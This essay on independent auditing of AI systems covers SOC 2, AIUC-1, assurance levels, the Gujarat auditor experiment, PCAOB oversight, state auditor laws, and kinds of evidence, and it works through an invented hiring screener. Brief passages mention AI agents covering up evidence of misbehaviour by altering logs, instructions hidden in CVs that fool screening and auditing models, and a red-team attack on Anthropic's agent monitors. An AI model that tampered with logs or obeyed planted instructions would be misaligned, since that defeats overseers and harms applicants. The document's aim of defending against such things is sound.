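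In a SOC 2 examination, by contrast, a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems, as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is mandatory. For the more demanding Type 2 report, the accountant tests whether the controls were well designed and whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

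AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers certification, auditing and insurance for agents, according to Schellman. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says the standard addresses concerns including security, safety, reliability, data privacy and accountability. Testers put the agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and test its behaviour at least every quarter. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes this process for Fieldguide, a company that sells AI agents to accounting firms. Fieldguide already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so outsiders have now examined its management system, its information controls and the behaviour of its agents.

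In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 certification together. They described the combination as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Suppose the invented screener also emails applicants and books interviews, which makes it an agent. In the SOC 2 examination, the accountant might check whether the vendor restricts which of its employees can open applicants' files. For AIUC-1, testers might hide an instruction in a CV to see whether the agent obeys it. The employer would learn more from both reports than from either one, but it would still have to read them to find out whether anyone had compared men's and women's scores.

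The word "comprehensive" comes from the organisations selling the service. AIUC owns the standard, accredits the auditors who apply it and offers insurance for the agents. Desai calls the joint offering "a promising step" but adds that better methods cannot guarantee credible results without competent and independent assessors. Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first auditor AIUC accredited.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

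Accountants choose between limited and reasonable assurance. For audits of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor has more access, spends more time and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
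|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | Most of what the company states | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some internal workings of key systems, safety documents, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
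| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

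An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. Typically, the auditor might conclude that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would not know whether staff follow the documents or whether the company has another system it did not mention. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count such a short engagement as an audit.

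At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read the records of release decisions and confirm that the model being audited is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but it could still miss sophisticated fraud.

An AAL-3 auditor may examine anything in the company and reviews major decisions as the company makes them, which would catch most concealment. But someone who believes the company would exploit every opportunity to cheat should still not rely on the auditor's conclusion when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for such cases and borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could one day be used to check whether the United States and China were keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

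They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, perhaps those that have built a system within three months of the best at the time. They do not recommend requiring the two highest levels yet. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their forecasts for both assume large investments in the necessary technology. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels.

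The AAL scale combines scope with depth of evidence. An AAL-1 report mostly concerns one system, whereas an AAL-3 report concerns the whole company. A reader of an AAL-1 report therefore has two reasons for caution, because the auditor looked at only part of the company and accepted much of what the company said about that part. Under limited and reasonable assurance, by contrast, two auditors can examine the same subject to different depths.

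Neither the vendor nor the employer in the invented example is a frontier developer, so the AALs do not apply to them directly. But the employer can ask similar questions about any report the vendor shows it. Suppose the auditor spent two weeks with a test account and accepted the vendor's word that every customer receives the same version. If the vendor was wrong, the auditor's results may not apply to the employer's screener.

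### How a narrow report misleads

A report can accurately describe what the auditor examined and still mislead readers about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". It often happens when a company has many systems and the auditor examines the best-known or best-behaved one. For example, a vendor of hiring software might commission an audit of its standard English-language screener and show the report to an employer buying a customised French version.

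Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose the auditor finds that men and women receive the same average score, but men's scores vary more, so men are overrepresented among both the highest and the lowest. If the employer interviews only the top 2% of applicants, it will invite a larger share of the men who applied than of the women. The finding about averages was correct, but the employer's cut-off produced a disparity that the auditor had no reason to look for.

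A security auditor may test the interface that customers use and miss weaker defenses behind it. A thief who can copy a model from the developer's internal storage, for example, can run it without the public service's protections. An audit report can also mislead readers if settings change after the audit, even if the underlying model stays the same.

To avoid such errors at frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as the main subject. Auditors would consider its models, software, computing hardware and decision-making together, including systems the company uses only internally. Such an audit is expensive, and a narrower one can still be worthwhile if the auditor states what it left out. When Wilson and colleagues audited Pymetrics, a hiring platform, they lacked access to some of its tools and restricted their work to a single product. They wrote that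 deciding what to exclude was as important as deciding what to audit.

Buyers also have to read those limits, and Desai advises executives to find out which safeguards the assessor examined and what it excluded. The employer could go further and write its question into the contract. If the contract requires only "an independent audit of the screener", the vendor can choose an easy subject, so the employer could instead require "a comparison of interview rates for men and women, using the version and cut-off score that we will use".

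### Is it too early to audit?

BSA (2026), a software industry lobby group, argues that governments are moving too early. In August 2026 it opposed SB 813, a California bill under which a state agency would register independent organisations to audit AI. BSA pointed out that audit methods vary with the type of system, the risk and the purpose of the audit. It argued that registering auditors now might favour particular methods before the field had matured, and would lend credibility to organisations of very uneven quality. The bill made audits voluntary, but BSA feared that companies would feel obliged to buy them as a defence against lawsuits. It preferred that companies run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems.

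BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose systems such organisations might audit, and EY, which sells AI audits. But the objection also has independent support. Davis and colleagues found little agreement on methods or on what to measure. Mökander warns that, without widely used standards, outsiders will struggle to verify claims that a system has been audited, and that such claims could make harms worse. For example, a biased screener with a meaningless certificate may do more damage than one with no certificate, because employers will question its scores less.

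The objection is stronger against audits that award a general pass than against those that test a specific claim. An auditor can calculate whether two average scores differ by more than two points without an international standard. BSA itself notes that the international committee on AI standards has already published more than 20 standards. Self-assessment, which BSA prefers, also depends on criteria. If nobody agrees on how to measure bias in a hiring tool, the vendor's staff face the same problem as an outside auditor, and they have more reason to choose a flattering measure.

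Brundage and colleagues reply to such doubts in part by arguing that audits help improve standards. As auditors and companies see which checks predict real failures, they can revise the criteria. The history of accountancy offers some support for this view. According to Mökander, Britain's first public accountancy organisations formed shortly after an 1844 Act required audited financial statements, so the legal duty came before the organised profession. The parallel is imperfect because merchants had been keeping books in broadly similar ways for centuries, whereas AI developers have no comparable tradition of recording how their systems behave.

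Audits will improve standards only if other people can learn from them. If every auditor uses a private method and only the client's board reads the report, no common standard may emerge. Criteria can also become fixed too soon. *Auditing large language models* cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Vendors could learn to pass a weak test of bias without reducing the bias. Standard-setters can limit that danger by revising criteria while auditors continue to use them. The AICPA is doing this with SOC 2 and will accept comments on new draft criteria until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

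## Choosing the auditor and deciding who pays

In the invented hiring example, suppose the vendor agrees to an independent audit of its screener. The vendor asks three firms for quotes, chooses one, negotiates the scope and pays the fee. A year later it decides whether to hire the same firm again. Most audits work this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

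When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the company that creates a risk bears the cost of checking it, and a willing client can give the auditor quick access. But the auditor's income then depends on the organisation that a bad report would embarrass. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose that client and, once word spreads, others. This pressure can sway an auditor even if nobody offers a bribe. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

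The conflict can affect an audit before any testing starts. One firm might propose to compare men's and women's interview rates at each customer's cut-off score, while a cheaper firm proposes an easier test that compares only average scores. The vendor could save money and avoid the harder test by choosing the cheaper firm. Later, the vendor's comments on the draft report could lead the auditor to change "the screener disadvantages women" to "the vendor could improve consistency between groups". Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. They note that frontier developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

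An audit firm may also end up judging its own work. Suppose its consultants designed the vendor's procedure for approving updates. If its auditors find that the procedure does not work, the firm has to admit that it sold bad advice.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

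The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

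Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for four changes, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
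3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare how honest auditors were under the two systems.

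Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a major air pollutant, exceeded the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. A reading there shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

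The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Some firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audit visits. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern probably reflects how the regulator punished violations, since the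 dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 1.5 times over a limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. Two years may also be too short to show whether the re-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors. A tentative estimate put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. 3ie helped fund the study, and its *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists the regulator's early involvement among the reasons the findings influenced policy.

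### How far the result applies to AI

Gujarat's auditors were certified, technically qualified and subject to rotation, and their reports were still unreliable, so requiring AI auditors to be certified would not be enough. The auditors' low prices are also a warning. If a firm offers to audit the invented screener for less than the cost of running the tests, the employer should ask which tests the firm will skip.

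Hiring software resembles Gujarat's factories in that many vendors sell similar products and an auditor can measure what those products do. A public body could assign auditors to vendors, pay them from a levy on the industry, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The vendor would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested, because an update before the repeat tests could change the scores.

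Random assignment and re-checks are harder to apply to frontier developers. There are only a few of these companies, and few auditors know enough to examine them. A randomly assigned auditor may need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly. A developer may also object to an auditor who works for its rivals. Some findings are matters of judgement, such as whether the head of safety has enough authority to stop a release. Honest auditors could disagree about that, so a re-check would not reliably expose a dishonest one.

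The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that punished serious violations, and many AI audits have no such regulator behind them.

### Enron and the overseer of auditors

In the best-known failure of American financial auditing, Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts and inflated profits. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* cites the case as evidence that auditors stake their reputations on what they sign, but that risk did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

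In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. The Act added re-checks like those in Gujarat, but companies still choose and pay their auditors, whereas in Gujarat auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common pool.

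The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms once every three years. Inspectors examine the files of selected audits and list, in Part I.A of their report, those in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The table shows how often that happened at the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and those for 2025 come from Flook (2026), *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

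| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected Big Four audits with Part I.A deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The 2025 deficiency rates ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG. The next two largest firms did much worse, with BDO at 34% and Grant Thornton at 33%. Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) reports that the board's staff saw improvement across a broad range of firms. Audits of brokerages remained poor. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier.

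A deficiency does not mean a company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, adds in its guide *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspectors focus on selected audits and areas of risk, so deficiency rates may not represent all of a firm's work or be comparable from year to year.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds of a drop as large as the recent one happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and asks whether the audits, the inspection methods or the regulator's attitude changed. The question is reasonable, since the PCAOB survived an attempt to abolish it and then had its budget cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant. The latest results came from a mostly new board and a changed inspection programme, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports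 of largest audit firms show improvements*. Outsiders cannot tell from the rates alone whether auditors became more careful or inspectors became more lenient. An overseer of AI auditors would have the same problem unless it kept some of its tests the same from year to year.

### Proposals for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI, which they call an "auditor of auditors". This non-profit would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which is formal recognition that the auditor is competent to do a particular kind of work. The accreditation programme would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, so a firm might qualify to audit a developer's security but not its tests for biological risks. Firms could form consortia to cover the gaps. The programme would define who is qualified to audit, which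 the White House Accord does not do.

They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it, and one who recently left a developer may be judging former colleagues or their own decisions. But few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and long bans would leave even fewer available. Other proposals include mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, which would gain business from wider auditing but would also have to follow these rules.

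Brundage and colleagues urge research into other ways to pay auditors but don't settle on one. A levy on developers could fund a pool like Gujarat's, but somebody would have to set the fees and assign the auditors fairly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if a bad system causes claims. However, they have little reason to look for harms that nobody can sue over. Governments could pay from taxes, but audits would then depend on annual budgets.

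Customers could also pay. In the invented example, the employer could hire the auditor and require the vendor to cooperate. The audit is likely to be more candid if the employer commissions it before signing the contract, when the employer wants to know the truth about the screener. After using the screener on thousands of applicants, the employer may prefer not to learn that the scores were unfair.

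### California's registry and Virginia's study

California has started to regulate AI auditors directly. The governor signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, along with SB 813, which BSA had opposed, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 gives a state agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit in the state without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An audit that tests only the invented vendor's own promise about average scores might fall outside the law.

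Auditors can register without passing a test of competence. They must list their certifications, the laws they audit under and the standards they apply, and the state must declare that it does not endorse the auditors. Audit teams must collectively have the necessary skills, but no examiner checks this in advance. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the registry, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

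The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from evaluating systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run. Individuals may not seek a job with the auditee while they work on its audit. Former employees of the auditee who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Legislators dropped an earlier rule that would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

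AB 1405 leaves the main conflict of interest in place because it lets auditees choose their own auditors and does not treat reasonable payment for an audit as, by itself, a prohibited interest. Licensed accountants satisfy the bill's independence requirements by following their profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

Virginia has moved more slowly. HB 797, as introduced, would have directed a state agency to license private verifiers, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that passed, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), ordered the commission to conduct a study instead. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, how other states assess AI and what a framework would cost. If it favoured a framework, it also had to assess whether licensing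 was feasible. Its report was due on 1 November 2026, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### Grading independence

California's rules concern people and money. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that this focus is too narrow when AI agents are audited or help with the audit. They propose giving each audit three separate grades, each from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard the evidence is to falsify.

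| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | Ordinary logs that the operator or provider could alter |
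| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records that nobody can alter unnoticed afterwards |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component | Records from secured hardware that also prevents fabrication at the outset |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an auditor under the auditee's control can ignore even perfect evidence. If a company will not disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared technology cannot exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the opinion.

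The middle column covers a problem that traditional independence rules leave out. Suppose the invented auditor uses an AI model to check whether the screener's summaries are faithful to the CVs. If the auditor's model and the screener's come from the same developer, both may mistake parental leave for unemployment, and the checking model would then approve the error. An applicant could also hide an instruction in a CV that fools both models.

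An auditor adds less when it tends to miss the same faults as the system it audits. If each misses a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, both miss 1% of faults if their misses are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind helps little, because *n* of them are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to roughly two independent votes. That study concerned judges scoring text, so the figure may not hold for audits.

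They also modelled an AI agent that handles a company's purchasing. An internal team that used the same model family as the agent and ordinary logs would catch and report 5.9% of two kinds of fault that the agent had missed, and none of two others. An external firm that used the same model family would catch and report only 8.9% of the kind of fault it handled worst, even with better records. An internal team with different models, a fixed-rule checking program and secured records would reach 51.6%. In these modelled cases, changing the auditor's technology therefore helps more than changing who employs the auditor.

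These figures rest on assumptions rather than observations. The 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other values the paper tries, and the model ignores faults that human auditors would find on their own. It also assumes that an external auditor paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it finds. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this is too high. Under the old system there, re-checks found 44% of readings over the legal limit, while auditors reported only about 16%. If AI auditors behaved similarly, the model would greatly understate the value of changing who pays.

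The overall grade can also mislead. That internal team gets an overall grade of 1 because of who controls it, yet in the model it outperforms an audit graded 2 in every column. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. A buyer can use the questions behind the grades without accepting the numbers. For example, the hypothetical employer could require the auditor to disclose which AI models it uses, check a sample of summaries by hand, and use a simple program to compare dates.

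### Who should check?

Accountancy firms have the most developed rules. They can lose their licences, have duties of confidentiality and have long tested whether people follow procedures. Their methods apply almost unchanged to checking whether an engineer approved every update. They know less about how models fail. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review in which Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that the six largest UK audit firms did not formally monitor how their own automated tools affected audit quality.

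Auditors need technical knowledge to judge whether a test is adequate. Testers may find a dangerous ability only when they give the model the right tools and instructions, and an auditor who cannot recognise a weak test may accept a developer's reassuring result. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, have this knowledge, but they depend on a few developers for access and sometimes for income. Philanthropic funding can replace that income, but evaluators would still need developers to give them access.

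Supporters of licensed private verifiers want to combine private expertise with public control. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes the idea, describes them as independent, expert-led bodies that verify whether AI systems meet safety standards. Private specialists could update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law, and the state could withdraw a lax verifier's licence. Gujarat's audit system had many of these features, including the power to strike off dishonest auditors, but competition still rewarded leniency. Licensing therefore needs to be backed by re-checks of the verifiers' work, and preferably someone other than the audited company should pay for the audit.

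A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can report bad findings without the risk of losing a client. A legislature can give it power to demand documents, and its staff can use classified information about weapons that no private firm could see. But governments change their priorities, as the PCAOB's recent troubles show. Public inspection can also fall short, which is why Gujarat turned to private auditors. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and speed.

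The evidence favours dividing the work between private auditors and a public body. Private auditors can do most of the testing, with accountants examining procedures and specialists examining models. The public body can assign auditors at random where possible, repeat some of their work and punish false reports. Random assignment may be impractical for frontier developers, but the public body can still recheck their audits.

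### Audits as rituals

Audits may also reassure people without improving anything, whoever performs them. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued this in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had spread from British finance into hospitals, universities and other public services. He wrote that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations reshaped their activities to produce records an auditor could check. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, the usual response was to demand more auditing. The invented vendor could likewise create a fairness committee whose minutes satisfy every auditor, without changing the screener's scores.

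Gujarat's old system fits this description. Plants bought reports that the regulator did not trust and reviewed mostly as a formality. Industry sued to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

But the same experiment is also evidence against Power's objection, because after the reform auditors told the truth more often and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. An audit can do more than reassure if someone else measures the result and someone with authority acts on it. Power's objection remains stronger where no such measurement exists, as when an auditor judges whether a board committee is effective. To check the audit of the screener, the invented employer can set aside a few hundred old applications that neither the vendor nor the auditor has seen, run them through the system and compare the results with the auditor's report.

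## Getting evidence and checking how the organisation is run

Even an independent auditor's conclusion is only as good as the evidence behind it, and the organisation being audited holds most of that evidence. In the hypothetical hiring example, the vendor has the screener's instructions, test results and records of past scores, and it employs the staff who remember why they made each choice. The auditor has to decide what to ask for and how far to trust it.

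### What each kind of evidence can establish

How useful a piece of evidence is depends on what the auditor wants to find out. For example, testing a model can show a lot about how it behaves, but it won't show who approved its release.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Strength on how the system behaves | Strength on how the company is run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the company has promised | Weak | Weak |
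| Interviews | How staff describe their work, and where to look next | Weak | Moderate |
| Logs | What the system did in real use, if they are complete and unaltered | Moderate | Moderate |
| Training and governance records | What went into the model, who approved it and what they knew | Moderate | Strongest |
| Query access to the model | How the system responds to the inputs the auditor tries | Strong | None |
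| Access to the model's internals | What information the model uses, and abilities that ordinary queries miss | Strongest | None |

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the invented screener marks down applicants who took a career break. The vendor says on its website that it doesn't. An engineer recalls in an interview that the team removed such a rule last spring, which gives the auditor a date to check, though the engineer may be mistaken or protecting a colleague. The auditor can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year gap and measure the effect for those CVs. The auditor could use logs to see how real applicants with gaps scored, but could find out who wrote the rule and whether anyone objected to it only from the vendor's records of changes.

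Staff surveys can be unreliable evidence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cited one in its February 2026 risk report as evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

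Written answers from a company are somewhat better, because the company can later be held to them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic answered an "assurance checklist" in writing, and METR used the answers as evidence. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

### Access to models, and beyond them

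Stephen Casper and colleagues sorted access into four types in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024):

- **Black-box:** the auditor submits inputs and reads the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also gets a limited view inside, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.
- **White-box:** the auditor can examine and experiment on the whole model, including its weights.
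- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor sees material about the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

An auditor with only black-box access has to guess which inputs will make a model fail. With white-box access, the auditor can search for them more systematically by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the output. The auditor can also train the model further to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that the developer trained it not to use.

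The hypothetical vendor could not give the auditor white-box access, because it can only query the model it licenses. It could show the auditor the instructions it wrote, but the weights belong to the model developer.

Since 2024, some outside evaluators have gained access to models that companies have not released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the unedited text a model generates while working through a problem. Evaluators have also tested companies' safeguards from the inside. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

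Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also get access to records of how a company allocates its computing power and makes decisions, with more access for audits meant to give more assurance. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have supported something similar. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedding evaluators inside the leading companies, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI backed independent evaluators with access like an employee's.

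### When the audited system writes the record

Giving an auditor extensive access does not help much if someone could have altered the material beforehand. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat how much the auditor sees and how easily someone could have falsified that material as separate questions.

Logs are especially vulnerable because the audited system often produces them. Suppose the screener sends interview invitations by email and its log lists 400 of them. The screener might have recorded some emails as sent even though a fault stopped them from going out. The auditor can compare the log with the employer's mail server records, which the screener does not control. If the vendor stores the log, its staff could also delete embarrassing entries before the auditor arrives.

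An AI agent with enough access could change the log too. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It recommended that companies give the tools that record their systems' actions the same protection as critical security infrastructure. In practice, that means keeping the logs where the agents being logged cannot write to them.

A log may be incomplete even if nobody has altered it. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that checked 3,413 public web addresses and computed a digest of each page, a short code that changes whenever the content does. The service had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, it had stopped at its reading limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes. The digests were correct and could have been signed and stored securely, but they covered only the beginning of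 each page.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. An auditor who checked the invented screener's log for these details might find that it omits every CV the software failed to open. If most of those CVs were scans of paper documents, the log would leave out the applicants the system had served worst.

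### Protecting the auditee's secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since a leak could expose a model's weights to thieves or a training method to competitors. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at a secure site under contracts that penalise leaks. Brundage and colleagues add that a company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or have an AI system summarise it for the auditors. The auditors would then have to check that system for errors too.

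METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the precautions an evaluator takes. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even in private conversations where everyone knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal something by elimination. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

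Attackers also target evaluators. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

These precautions make it harder for others to check an evaluator's work. If only three researchers are allowed to see a model's outputs, their colleagues cannot easily find errors in how those three interpreted them.

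METR has a SOC 2 report on its security, but only a Type 1 report, which covers how controls were designed on a particular date. It doesn't cover whether they worked over a period, as a Type 2 report would. Auditors of AI companies need to check both the design and the operation of every control they rely on.

### Testing a control

An auditor first tests a control's design, by asking whether it would prevent the failure if everyone followed it. The invented vendor requires a senior engineer to approve every update to the screener. To test the design, the auditor might follow one recent update from the first proposal to its release and ask:

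- Does the engineer see the results of the fairness tests before deciding?
- Does a change to the screener's written instructions count as an update, or only a change to its code?
- Can anyone release an update without approval, for example in an emergency?
- Can the engineer refuse without being overruled by the sales team?

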